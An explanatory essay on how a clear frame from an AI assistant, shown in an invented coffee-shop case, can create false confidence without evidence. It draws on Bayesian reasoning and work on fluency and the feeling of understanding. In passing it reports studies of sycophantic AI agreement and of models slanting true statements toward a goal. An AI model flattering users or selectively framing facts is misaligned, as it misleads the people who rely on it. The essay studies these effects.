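# Fluent framing and false resolution in AI-assisted reasoning

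## What separates a clear frame from an answer

People who bring a muddled problem to an AI assistant often get back a clear description of what kind of problem it is and which facts matter. This description is a frame. Good frames save people a lot of time, but they can also produce false resolution, the feeling that a question is settled when the person has learned nothing that could settle it.

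In an invented case, an online coffee shop's repeat orders fall from 30% of all orders to 22%. The owner gives a recent price rise a 40% chance of being the main cause, late deliveries 35%, and the time of year 25%. She writes all this to an assistant, which replies that this is "a trust problem, not a pricing problem", since people come back to a shop they can rely on. She recognises her situation at once, and now feels 80% sure that late deliveries are the main cause.

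### What the reply changed

The reply gave the trouble a name, which let the owner group what had been separate annoyances, such as the late parcels and a few emails she answered slowly. It also shifted her attention from the price list to service. This did more than repeat her own view, since she had mainly suspected price.

*Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding* (Camp, 2019) describes these effects more exactly. A frame is a slogan, diagram or other vehicle that serves as an open-ended principle for organising someone's intuitive thinking about a subject. It makes some features of the subject more prominent, so the person notices and recalls them sooner. It makes some more central, so they explain more of the others. Camp roughly measures a feature's centrality by how much of the person's thinking would have to change if the feature dropped out. Before the reply,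 the owner could have forgotten about the late parcels and still had two decent stories, but afterwards very little would be left without them. Camp also notes that a new way of seeing a subject sometimes "clicks" into place with sudden illumination, which fairly describes the owner's reaction.

A name alone may make an interpretation feel more settled. *LLMs as Epistemic Accelerators*, an undated post on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, describes a sequence in which someone makes a small observation, forms a plausible interpretation, and gets a model's help in naming it, after which the interpretation feels more stable. The post argues its point without measurements, but the sequence closely fits the case of the shop.

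The assistant had only the owner's message and whatever it had learned in training about shops in general. It did not look at the order book or speak to customers, so the exchange contains no direct observation of the shop.

### How much evidence the owner would have needed

Evidence, in the sense that matters here, is an observation or report that is more likely if one hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures its strength: how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects that ratio to belief. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. In the form that University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives, it reads:

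**posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds**

Before the observation, the owner gave late deliveries a probability of 35%, so the prior odds were 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54. Afterward she gave them 80%, so the posterior odds were 0.80 / 0.20, or 4. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.4.

So to justify her new confidence, she would have needed to find evidence 7.4 times as probable if late deliveries caused the fall as if something else did. A fact with a 74% chance of turning up in the first case and a 10% chance in the second would be enough. So would one with chances of 37% and 5%, because only the ratio matters, as DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby explain on the forum LessWrong. A fact that fits late deliveries well, but fits a price rise nearly as well, falls far short of that ratio.

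A likelihood ratio of 7.4 could have come from several sources. The shop's delivery records might supply one, but nobody has looked at them. The reply might have reminded the owner of something she had left out of her estimate, such as three regular customers who complained about late parcels and then stopped ordering. In that case the complaints are the evidence and the reply only prompted her memory. The reply might itself be evidence, to the extent that assistants say "trust" more often about shops with delivery trouble than about shops with other trouble. Or the owner may simply feel that the frame fits. That feeling can mislead her, because the frame fits facts she had already used to arrive at 35%, and she would be counting them twice. If none of the other sources applies, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should still be at 35%.

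Even if she fully believed the assistant's denial and ruled out price, her confidence in late deliveries would rise only to 58%, because late deliveries and the time of year would split the remainder 35 to 25. To reach 80%, she must also cut the weight of the season from 25 to below 9, but the reply doesn't mention the season. The contrast between price and late deliveries has led her to discount a third explanation that neither she nor the assistant discussed.

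Late deliveries may well have caused the fall. Her resolution would still be false in the sense used here, because the term describes how she became confident.

### A form that models favour

Current language models often use the kind of contrast found in the reply. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied its Mandarin equivalent in the answers of five commercial models and found it 2.5 to 9.2 times as dense as in human writing. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had models write scientific papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 papers published in 2019. GPT-6-sol used the exact form of the shop reply, "X, not Y", 1.23 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.04 in the original papers. The older GPT-4o hardly used it. On the web at large, which includes both human and machine writing, Pew Research Center's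 *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* found that "negative parallelism" rose from 0.87 uses per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 2.36 at the start of 2026.

These are counts of a phrase, mostly outside the setting of personal advice, and they leave open what readers came to believe. Peng and colleagues did go further and ask what the contrast contributes. Of 307 uses by models, they classed only 1.3% as defective, for instance because the sentence rejected something true. Another 52.8% were correct but unneeded, mostly because nothing in the context had raised the rejected alternative or because the answer had already dealt with it. (The human share was 33.3%, from a sample of just 33 uses.)

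One of their illustrations resembles the shop case. A technician writes that the bottleneck in a slow computer is the disk, not the processor. The contrast adds nothing if nobody had mentioned the processor, but it is informative if the user has just reported that a faster one did not help. The shop reply also rejects an explanation already under consideration, since price was the owner's leading suspicion. But the computer's user had evidence against the processor from trying a new one, while the owner has not tried changing her prices. A correction can therefore be exactly what the conversation called for and still have no evidence behind it.

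### Frames, claims and hallucinations

A frame describes what kind of problem something is and which facts matter. "This is a trust problem" is a frame. It directs attention, but no particular finding would refute it, and people make claims only later, when they act on it. The assistant could instead have written a factual claim, such as "A fifth of September's parcels arrived more than two days late," which the courier's log would confirm or refute. "Regular customers left because their parcels came late" is an explanation, and it would be doubtful if the customers who left had received everything on time. "Repeat orders will be back at 28% by March if deliveries recover" is a prediction, which the owner can check by fixing the deliveries and waiting.

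Ordinary talk doesn't clearly separate frames from answers. Most people would hear "not a pricing problem" as a denial that the price rise caused the fall, which is half an explanation. The owner supplied the other half when she interpreted "trust" as "late deliveries", a phrase the assistant never used. The distinction still matters for reading the research, because most experiments on people and AI have given participants answers or explanations. Their findings apply to frames only by analogy, and the analogy may be weak in places.

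A more cautious reply would be, "Regular customers come back because they trust a shop. Try looking at the fall as a trust problem." This reply contains one broadly true generalization and one suggestion, and whether the frame is any good depends on the shop.

- It is apt if broken promises of several kinds really did drive customers away. Camp's standard is that an apt frame sorts things into categories that follow how they actually occur and that serve the purpose at hand, so that the person who uses it predicts better and intervenes with more success.
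- It is useless if everything fits it. A price rise can feel like a betrayal, and so can a favourite blend that is out of stock in summer. If all three of the owner's suspects count as trust problems, the word separates none of them.
- It is wrong if the customers went to a cheaper rival. The owner changes her courier, the price stays where it is, and repeat orders go on falling. Camp warns of this too: the intuitive power of a frame can blind people to facts they already know that do not fit it, and to others they have yet to meet.

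Someone who checked the reply sentence by sentence would find nothing to correct in any of the three cases.

This sets the error apart from hallucination, the best-known fault of language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for overconfident, plausible falsehoods. They asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different dates, all wrong. A birth certificate would show that each date was wrong, but no document could disprove the suggestion to "try looking at the fall as a trust problem" in the same way.

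Wider definitions of hallucination bring it closer to false resolution. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) includes output that is merely unsupported, and Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative definition that covers anything without grounds in the training data or the prompt. The definition that best fits the shop example comes from *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), which separates output backed by evidence (the user's data, a retrieved page, a calculation) from output that comes only from training. It treats both kinds as necessary and places the fault in presenting the second kind as the first. The original reply arguably does this when it flatly says "not a pricing problem". The cautious reply does not, but the owner could still come away from it 80% sure. False resolution happens in the reader, so even a text without hallucination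 or any other fault can cause it.

It is well established that people can mislead others with true statements. *JANUS* (2026) tests whether models slant factual messages towards a goal. It builds on earlier work showing that communicators steer interpretation through what they select and emphasise, and that people use true statements strategically to create false impressions, a practice called paltering. The assistant in the shop can create a false impression without such a strategy, because any frame involves selection.

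### Confidence and what it is worth

A single case cannot show whether the owner's confidence is sound, because being 80% confident that late deliveries caused the fall is compatible with either outcome. Judging her confidence requires a series of cases and two measures. Calibration is how closely her stated confidence matches the share of her answers that prove correct. Discrimination is the extent to which she gives correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

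Suppose the owner diagnoses twenty problems and discusses each one with an assistant. The replies change none of her diagnoses, but they are clear, and each raises her confidence by 20 points.

| Diagnoses | Correct | Confidence before the reply | Confidence after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten she was surer of | 7 | 70% | 90% |
| Ten she was less sure of | 5 | 50% | 70% |

Before the replies, she is perfectly calibrated. When she says 70%, she is right seven times in ten, and when she says 50%, she is right five times in ten. Afterwards, her average confidence is 80%, but only 60% of her diagnoses are correct. She feels better informed about every problem, but her discrimination is unchanged, so she is no better at telling which diagnosis to act on. Her average confidence was 62% for correct diagnoses and 58% for incorrect ones before the replies, and it is 82% and 78% after them, so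 the gap is still four points.

Different replies might have raised her confidence in the twelve correct diagnoses to 75% and lowered it to about 38% in the eight incorrect ones. Her average confidence would have stayed at 60%, but the conversations would have been useful. A study that reports only a rise in confidence therefore doesn't show whether people had good reason to become more confident.

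### Three views of the feeling

One view is that clarity itself is the problem, because people normally stop looking once a problem feels understood, and a clear frame gives them that feeling. Another is that a good frame deserves some trust, because a description that brings order to scattered facts is, to that extent, more likely to be right. A third is that biased agreement does more harm. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that such agreement makes people surer of what they already believed without bringing them closer to the truth.

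## The case that clarity stops inquiry too early

After reading the reply, the coffee shop's owner could still have checked the courier's records or written to a few customers who had stopped ordering. On the first of the three views, the main harm is that she no longer saw a reason to. The fall in orders had puzzled her, and the reply ended her puzzlement before she had looked at any evidence.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen stated this view most fully in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), before today's assistants existed. He argues that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when they have thought enough, and that this feeling can come from something other than understanding.

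### A signal to stop

Nguyen uses "clarity" to mean only the experience that usually goes with understanding, which a person can have without understanding anything. He starts from the fact that nobody has time to finish their everyday investigations. A voter comparing candidates, or a business owner comparing couriers, could always find one more relevant fact. People therefore need some way to estimate when they have done enough for now. Sometimes they can set a threshold beforehand, such as taking the first courier who charges under £4 a parcel. But a question like "why did repeat orders fall?" has no such threshold. Nguyen supposes that people then go largely by feel, taking confusion as a sign to keep going and clarity as a sign that they can move on.

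Nguyen doesn't claim that clarity is the only such signal, or that the human mind has to work this way. The stop also doesn't have to be final. Justin Dallmann has proposed that limited reasoners do best to keep their open questions in a queue ordered by priority, and Nguyen suggests that clarity moves a question down the queue. On this account, the owner never decides that the matter is closed, but she has wages to pay and beans to order, and the courier's records never get back to the top of her list.

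Any such signal must be fallible, because the owner could know that she fully understood the fall in orders only by carrying out the investigation that the signal is supposed to spare her. A mistaken signal is also unusually hard to catch, because it ends the kind of inquiry that exposes most errors. Nguyen compares this kind of error to a film in which the crooks hack the system that controls the security cameras.

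Stopping may even look sensible to the person who does it. Suppose a better courier would cost the owner an extra £3,000 and would win back £8,000 if late deliveries caused the fall, but nothing otherwise. She could find out for certain by surveying her former customers for £1,000. If she is 80% confident that late deliveries were the cause, she expects to gain £3,400 by switching at once, or £4,000 minus the price of the survey by surveying first. The survey is worth only £600 to her, so she skips it. At 35% confidence, switching at once would lose money on average, while surveying first would bring in £1,750 before the price of the survey, so she should pay for it. If the reply raised her confidence from 35% to 80% without giving her any evidence, it led her to skip a check that she had good reason to make.

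Nguyen thinks people need a feeling to guide them because they don't do calculations like these. But the example fits his sympathy for those who stop too soon. He contrasts his account with the philosopher Quassim Cassam's, which attributes one man's belief in a conspiracy theory to gullibility and other faults of character. Nguyen thinks a careful person with limited time is exposed to the same danger.

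### Producing the feeling without the understanding

Nguyen relies partly on experiments in which people more readily accepted statements that were easy to read. He concedes that ease alone may not make someone drop an important question. He thinks a fuller imitation of understanding would be more likely to do so, and therefore asks what real understanding feels like.

Someone who understands a subject sees how its facts connect and has a model that helps them predict events and sort new cases. Nguyen distinguishes two experiences that come with understanding. One is epiphany, when facts that didn't seem to fit suddenly do. The other is facility, which lasts longer, when a person can classify new cases quickly, explain them easily and pass the explanation on. A manipulator who wanted to give people these experiences without the understanding would therefore offer a few simple categories that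 connect neatly and apply to almost everything.

The manipulator also has two advantages over an honest inquirer. The imitation only has to hold up until the target stops looking, and the manipulator can leave out awkward facts that an honest inquirer would have to accommodate.

Nguyen's first example is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, as Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella analysed him. Limbaugh divided the world into his own side and the malevolent forces that opposed it, with no reasonable moderates in between. Sincere disagreement between decent people is normally hard to explain, but a listener who accepted this picture could immediately attribute it to a corrupt elite that controlled the press, the universities and the sciences. Criticism then strengthened the picture. Limbaugh had predicted that the press would accuse him of falsehoods, so each accusation confirmed his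 prediction. Listeners could also explain the accusation away easily, which felt like further understanding. Nguyen finds the same satisfaction among believers in a flat Earth, one of whom told CNN that life and the universe now felt "more manageable".

In the second example, nobody is trying to mislead anyone. At a university where Nguyen once worked, every department had to show the quality of its teaching in numbers. If students did well on multiple-choice tests of critical thinking, staff entered the scores in a database as support for several "learning outcomes", including one for moral reflection. The outcomes for each class supported claims about the department, which supported claims about the university and its core values, such as "Community". New scores updated the whole chain automatically. Nguyen could see exactly how each number supported the next, and he could justify his courses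 in terms that administrators understood and acted on. People who work fluently inside such a system may stop asking whether its measures are the right ones, for instance whether a multiple-choice test is a good measure of moral reflection.

Both examples are closer to frames than most research on AI is, because in each of them people acquire a set of categories for sorting events. The owner can use "a trust problem" in a similar way. Nearly any complaint fits it, so she can explain each new one as soon as it arrives. But Limbaugh's listeners heard him repeatedly and university staff return to the database every year, while the owner read only one message. Nguyen's examples don't show whether a single sentence can have a similar effect.

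He expects false clarity to last longest where mistakes are hard to see. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when their bridges fall, but nothing so obvious happens to someone with a bad theory of morality. The shop is between these two cases. The owner's decisions will eventually affect sales, but if orders rise in December after she changes courier, the season may be the cause.

Nguyen argues for all this without reporting new data. He calls his central supposition a plausible hypothesis that would tie together findings from psychology, sociology and history, and he asks for more empirical work on it.

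### Older doubts about the "aha"

In *Explanation as Orgasm and the Drive for Causal Knowledge* (2000), the psychologist Alison Gopnik had already separated the feeling of understanding from its usual cause. She proposes that people have a mental system for building maps of cause and effect, and that using it evolved to be pleasurable because the pleasure motivates people to use it. An unexplained fact produces an unsettled "hmm", and an explanation produces a satisfying "aha". The title compares the "aha" to sexual pleasure because people seek both for their own sake, though each evolved because it served something else.

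An explanation can bring pleasure without serving its purpose in more than one way. Sometimes the "aha" has no content, as in mystical experiences in which everything suddenly makes sense. Gopnik also gives the example of a solution that comes in the middle of the night and falls apart when the person tries to read their bedside notes. She compares such episodes to hallucinations. In other cases, the system works normally but reaches a false result, which is more like a visual illusion. The owner's "aha" would be this second kind if price or the season turned out to be the cause, because her explanation, that late parcels wore down her customers' trust, is a real causal story that would still make sense written down.

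That makes her mistake harder to notice than the midnight one. But Gopnik only partly supports the first view. She holds that the "aha" usually accompanies real theory-building, and that the system evolved because it gives people a truer picture of causes "in general and over the long run", especially in childhood. The system can be useful even if it sometimes misleads, just as eyesight is useful despite illusions. She compares science to optometry, which corrects the flaws of a system that mostly works.

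The philosopher J. D. Trout is much more critical of the feeling of understanding. *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) describes it as a kind of confidence, reinforced by hindsight, and a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. Ptolemy was sure that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, and Trout supposes that the physician Galen found it deeply satisfying to attribute melancholy to black bile. Darwin and Copernicus were also confident, and they were right or nearly right. The feeling accompanied both good and bad explanations, and Trout thinks it made the bad ones last longer.

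Trout supports this with other researchers' experiments. In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about causes of death and had them state the odds that their answers were right. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 should be correct about 99% of the time, but only 73% were. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, people were right only 85% to 90% of the time. In an earlier study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering that they had rated the actual outcomes as more likely than they really had.

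Hindsight matters for the shop because the owner is also explaining a past event. Trout describes an explanation as one line drawn through many events, which someone could have drawn differently. Once it is drawn, the outcome looks inevitable and the search looks complete. Nearly two decades before Nguyen, Trout suggested that the settled feeling may be what "prompts a stopping rule".

The experiments measured confidence in factual answers and memory for forecasts, but not whether anyone felt an "aha" or whether those who felt it stopped looking sooner. Trout extends the findings to "why" questions by saying that there is no reason to think their answers are any different, which is reasonable but untested by these studies. The historical cases also do not support Trout's claim that false experiences of understanding have outnumbered true ones. Galen's and Ptolemy's errors are famous, but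 nobody has counted the ordinary occasions when someone felt they understood something, such as a leaking tap, and was right.

Job and admissions interviews offer a closer parallel to the owner's situation. Trout cites several studies in which interviewers predicted applicants' later performance less accurately after an unstructured conversation than they would have without one. The conversations left the interviewers with irrelevant impressions and a sense of insight. Trout thinks they trusted these impressions because they felt able to "read" people.

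Trout and Nguyen disagree about what to do. Trout wants scientists to set the feeling aside and judge an explanation by its accuracy. Nguyen thinks that suits scientific communities that can work on a question for generations, but the owner has to choose a courier this month and needs some rough signal.

### From explanations to AI answers

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett apply this line of thought to scientists' use of AI. They argue that AI tools appeal to scientists by promising to overcome human limits, but can also exploit those limits, so that scientists believe they understand more than they do. In one of the illusions they describe, researchers may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those their AI tools can test.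 The owner, who stopped thinking about the season, may likewise feel she has weighed every possible cause. Like Nguyen, Messeri and Crockett offer an argument but no experiment of their own.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They use "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. They trace it to the shift from search engines, which return a list of documents for users to compare, to language models, which return one finished text that leaves out the disagreements between sources. If the owner had searched for reasons why repeat orders fall, she might have found pages on price, delivery, seasons and competitors, and their variety alone could have kept her from settling on one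 explanation.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. It is therefore a different problem from hallucination, and better models would not cure it. The researchers expect them to make it worse, because people more easily mistake fluency for reliability as text becomes more persuasive.

One difficulty is that people routinely skip evaluation, often rightly. A patient who takes a doctor's word for a diagnosis has not judged it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that the doctor has, while a language model would not have. They compare human and machine judgment at seven stages, from perception to values, and conclude that models form no beliefs and cannot monitor their own uncertainty. They regard a model's "I'm not sure" as more text, with no internal signal behind it.

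They assert this last point based on how models work but do not test it, so it is a weak part of the argument. The charge that users of AI are worse off than patients depends heavily on it. The claim about users' attention does not, because even an adviser with excellent judgment can present a conclusion so polished that the listener never asks what supports it. The owner's case is slightly different because the assistant gave her a frame, which influenced her question before she had any answer to evaluate.

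*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* (Cruz, 2026) also argues from how the models work. Cruz grants that they are a major technical development and useful for some tasks, but attributes most of their progress to greater computing power and more data, and says they still make predictions from patterns of what tends to occur together. This is again an argument, and like the other works on AI described here, it does not measure whether a clear frame leads people to stop inquiring sooner, the step on which the first view most depends.

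### Clarity without a manipulator

The main objection to applying Nguyen's argument to assistants is that his most vivid cases involve people who want to mislead. Limbaugh had a political cause to advance, whereas the assistant gains nothing if the owner blames her courier. Nguyen's mechanism may not carry over to assistants either, because fake clarity can outdo real clarity when a manipulator is free to ignore the truth, and the companies that build assistants try to make them accurate.

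Nguyen anticipates the first half of this. An environment can be hostile, in the sense that it exposes a person's weak points, without anyone intending it to be. The deep sea is one example. An excellent pastry shop is hostile to his attempts to eat healthily, although the baker only wants to make good pastry. The university's database is similar, since administrators had good reasons to want comparable numbers. Nguyen adds that a feature may spread because of an effect that nobody planned. If a metric survives and other institutions copy it because people find it seductively clear, then its seductiveness has become part of its function.

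Something similar could happen to assistants. Developers adjust their models partly using human ratings. If raters prefer replies that make a problem feel understood, later models will produce more of them, even if the replies are wrong and no one at the company wants this. The growing use of the "X, not Y" contrast would fit this explanation, but counting how often it appears cannot establish why it spread.

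The part of the objection about accuracy is harder to answer, but it applies less to frames than to factual claims, because no record can refute a frame. An assistant that never wrote a false sentence could still offer whichever frame made the scattered facts look tidiest. In that respect, it would have much the same freedom as Nguyen's manipulator.

So this weakness can do harm even when no one is manipulating people, but how much harm depends on their surroundings. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that ease of processing is a useful guide to truth where people meet more true statements than false ones. If most of the clear frames that assistants offer are also good, users will usually lose little by stopping when things feel clear.

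Nguyen's remedy is a second habit to guard against the first. Many people have learned to be suspicious of snacks that taste a little too good, and he thinks they should be just as suspicious of ideas that explain everything without effort, and investigate them further. He also values openly unfinished language, such as metaphor, because its vagueness reminds people that they have more to find out. If the owner follows this advice strictly, she will spend the most time checking the frames that fit her shop best, even though some of them fit because they are right.

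## The case that a good frame is worth trusting

An owner who distrusted every clear description would lose good advice along with bad. People often solve a problem by finding a better way to describe it, and an adviser who describes problems well may also be good at diagnosing them. On this view, the owner had some reason to feel surer after reading the reply. The earlier calculation left her at 35% unless the reply added evidence, but it holds only if she had already worked out everything her own facts implied.

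### Learning without looking

A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes will cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. Cutting off two opposite corners leaves 62 squares, and the puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover them. Most people start by trying layouts, but there are far too many to try. The puzzle becomes easy when described in terms of colour. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, and no layout can work. The solver learns something from this description despite already knowing how a chessboard is coloured.

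The Bayesian theory behind the likelihood ratio has trouble with this. It normally requires coherence, which means that people's probabilities should never lead them to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Anyone who bets against a logical truth is bound to lose, so a coherent person must be certain of every logical and mathematical truth, a requirement called logical omniscience. Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, finds it absurd that, under this theory, people can be rational without knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, but are irrational if they don't know the smallest prime number above one million.

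Others had already tried to loosen the requirement. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that people need to respect only the logical facts they know. The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone, just as a chess player's estimate of a position changes with analysis even when no piece has moved.

In 1915, Einstein argued for new equations of gravity by showing that they explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Everyone was already certain of the oddity, so its probability was 1 whether or not the equations were right. That made the likelihood ratio 1, which means the oddity itself should not have changed Einstein's confidence in the equations. But his confidence rose, and Garber attributes this to his learning that the equations implied the oddity.

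The owner could learn in a similar way. Suppose she delivers to nearby customers herself, by bicycle. She knows that they pay the new prices, that their coffee has never come late, and that they reorder as often as before, but she has never put these facts together. The word "trust" makes her ask which customers she has let down, and she realises that the ones who stayed always got their coffee on time. If this pattern has an 80% chance of appearing when late deliveries are the cause and a 20% chance otherwise, it should raise her confidence that they are the cause from 35% to 68%. This would not be false resolution, because even without opening any files she would have learned something that bears on the question.

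Garber also says that an old fact adds nothing to the credibility of a hypothesis if someone built the hypothesis to account for that fact and knew from the start that it would. The assistant was replying to the owner's message, so she should expect its frame to fit whatever the message contained. She can still learn something from the bicycle customers because she had never mentioned them.

Philosophers disagree about whether Garber's theory captures this kind of learning. Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* argues that no approach of this type can solve the problem of old evidence. The theory is also harder to apply to frames, because Garber mostly assumes, for simplicity, that a theory logically implies the known facts, while "a trust problem" can at best explain them. Later philosophers extended the approach to looser explanations, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions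 to the problem of old evidence* argues that their solutions are either unsound or under-motivated. The chessboard still shows that people can learn this way. But philosophers have no agreed formula for how much confidence a newly noticed connection should add, so the owner's 68% is only as reliable as her guesses of 80% and 20%.

### What a new description makes possible

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, explains how people can learn from what is already in their heads. What they can do with knowledge depends on the form it takes. Rewriting a Roman numeral in Arabic digits adds no information, but makes it easier to see whether the number is even and allows different methods of addition. A good frame can likewise make a muddled problem easier to reason about without adding information.

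Lombrozo reviews many experiments on this kind of learning. Students who explained material to themselves learned it better, and gained most on problems that went beyond what they had studied. In another study, people who compared two groups of robots were more likely than a control group to discover a subtle rule that distinguished the two kinds of robot. Lombrozo grants that thinking doesn't guarantee truth, but adds that explaining can sometimes improve later inquiry even when the explanation is false, for instance by making people notice that two of their beliefs conflict. Trying to understand something can therefore have the opposite effect from the one Nguyen worries about, where a feeling of understanding ends inquiry.

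In these studies, however, the learners did the explaining or comparing themselves, whereas the owner was given her frame ready-made. Lombrozo describes a related result from AI research, in which software agents that learned to produce explanations did better on some reasoning tasks than agents that received them. Software agents are a distant parallel to a shop owner, but the result suggests that she would gain more by working with the frame than by just receiving it.

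The owner can check whether the frame has led her to a new conclusion by writing out her reasoning. Lombrozo argues in *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life* that people can restate what they learned by thinking as an explicit argument. The owner could write her reasoning about the bicycle customers in three sentences, and a friend could then object that local customers may be loyal for other reasons. If she can write only that the fall is "a trust problem", she has probably not drawn a new conclusion from the frame.

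### When ease is a fair sign of truth

A clear frame is also easy to take in. Psychologists call the experience of this ease processing fluency. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, ask when people are justified in using fluency as a sign of truth. They adopt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if the process behind it produces true beliefs often enough. They take "often enough" to mean better than chance, or more than half the time.

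They begin with Bayes' rule, where P(true | easy) is the probability that a statement is true, given that it is easy to process:

**P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]**

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements a person has met before, since repetition makes statements easier to process. They assume that repetition has the same effect on true and false statements. P(easy | true) and P(easy | false) are then equal and cancel out, which leaves P(true | easy) = P(true). If 90% of the statements a person has met are true, so are 90% of the easy ones. By their standard, trusting ease is therefore justified as long as most of the statements a person meets are true.

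They also estimate how well people do in practice. In an earlier experiment, students accepted about 60% of the statements they had seen half an hour before. If they did the same with 100 easy statements, of which 90 were true, they would correctly accept 54 and correctly reject 4. They would be right 58 times, which is only slightly better than guessing. Someone who accepted all 100 would be right 90 times.

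The cancelling also shows that if true and false statements are equally easy, the feeling of ease has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so adds no evidence. The 90% comes entirely from the person's surroundings, and someone who felt no ease could rely on it just as well.

Ease is stronger evidence of truth when the comparison includes statements people have never encountered. A reviewer of the paper supposed that one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true ones feel easy, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones. Ease would then be very strong evidence of truth, with a likelihood ratio of about 333. But true statements are so rare in this example that only a quarter of the easy ones would be true.

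Reber and Unkelbach give reasons to expect that most statements people encounter are true, though they have no direct count. Speakers usually say what they believe. There is also only one correct height for the Great Pyramid and any number of wrong ones, so people should hear the correct figure more often than any particular mistake. Advertising and political campaigns are exceptions, because they can repeat a falsehood until it feels familiar.

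Of their reasons, coherence is the most relevant to frames. True statements cannot contradict one another, and experiments suggest that people process related words more easily than unrelated ones, even when they do not notice the relation. A frame that makes scattered facts fit together may therefore feel easy for a good reason. But coherence cannot decide between several coherent explanations. The owner could tell a consistent story about price, about late deliveries or about the season.

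In 2010, there was no evidence on whether true statements are easier to process than false ones. If they are, ease is a better sign of truth than Reber and Unkelbach assumed. *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) tested this in five experiments with 712 participants. People found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. True calculations were also easier to read than false ones, and in a separate experiment easier to listen to. However, a large replication of the first experiment found no such difference when people did not know whether the statements were true. Ease depended on what people already believed, so it could not help them with questions they had yet to answer.

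The owner's question is of this kind, since she does not know why orders fell. Part of the reply was something she has surely heard many times, that customers come back to shops they trust, and this is broadly true. The suggestion that her own shop has a trust problem was new, and Reber and Unkelbach explicitly leave new statements out of their analysis. Schwarz (2018) explains in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* that people are sensitive to how easy something feels but not to where the ease comes from, so she may not notice the difference, and the familiar generalization can make the untested suggestion feel just as sound.

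### The frame as testimony

The owner can also treat the reply like a remark from an experienced shopkeeper and ask how reliable the adviser is. Lombrozo counts testimony as a form of observation. The owner has observed that this assistant chose the "trust" frame after reading her message. That choice is evidence that late deliveries are the cause in her shop if the assistant chooses this frame more often when they are the cause than when they are not.

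Suppose it offers the frame to 70% of owners whose orders fell because of late deliveries, and to 35% of owners whose orders fell for another reason. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.35, or 2. Her prior odds of 0.54 double to 1.08, and her confidence rises from 35% to about 52%. Other rates would give other results:

| Frame offered when late deliveries are the cause | Frame offered when they are not | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence afterwards |
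|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 1 | 35% |
| 70% | 35% | 2 | 52% |
| 70% | 9.4% | 7.4 | 80% |
| 35% | 70% | 0.5 | 21% |

If the assistant offers the frame equally often whether or not late deliveries are the trouble, its reply should not change the owner's confidence, however well it is written. An assistant that told every owner they had a trust problem would never miss a case of late deliveries, but its reply would not be evidence of one. To justify the owner's 80% confidence, the assistant would have to offer the frame to fewer than one in ten of the shops with some other trouble.

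We can therefore test a frame by asking whether the assistant would have offered it even if it were false. A frame makes no definite claim, so the owner first has to decide what would make it false for her purposes. She can then ask whether the assistant would still have said "trust" if late deliveries had not caused the fall. She could get a rough answer by describing to it a few other shops whose troubles turned out to come from price or the season, without revealing the cause. If the assistant calls those trust problems too, she should give its reply about her own shop little weight.

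The reply can be evidence even though the assistant read only what the owner had written. The assistant would be equally likely to say "trust" to two owners who sent exactly the same message, even if only one of them had lost customers to late deliveries. But owners with different troubles tend to write different messages. Perhaps those with delivery trouble more often mention that customers have been emailing them, and the assistant learned this pattern in training but the owner doesn't know it. The assistant may also work out something from her facts that she missed. Lombrozo gives an example in which GPT-4 first said that 420 is not 60% of 700, then did the multiplication and corrected itself without feedback. If the owner had already taken everything in her message into account, and knew as much about shops as the assistant, the reply would tell her nothing new.

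Asking the assistant again would not help much either, because it would probably repeat its answer for the same reasons, whether or not it was right. If a second, independent adviser with the same rates also said "trust", her odds would double again and her confidence would reach 68%. But different assistants may share mistakes if they learned from similar text.

### What this view concedes

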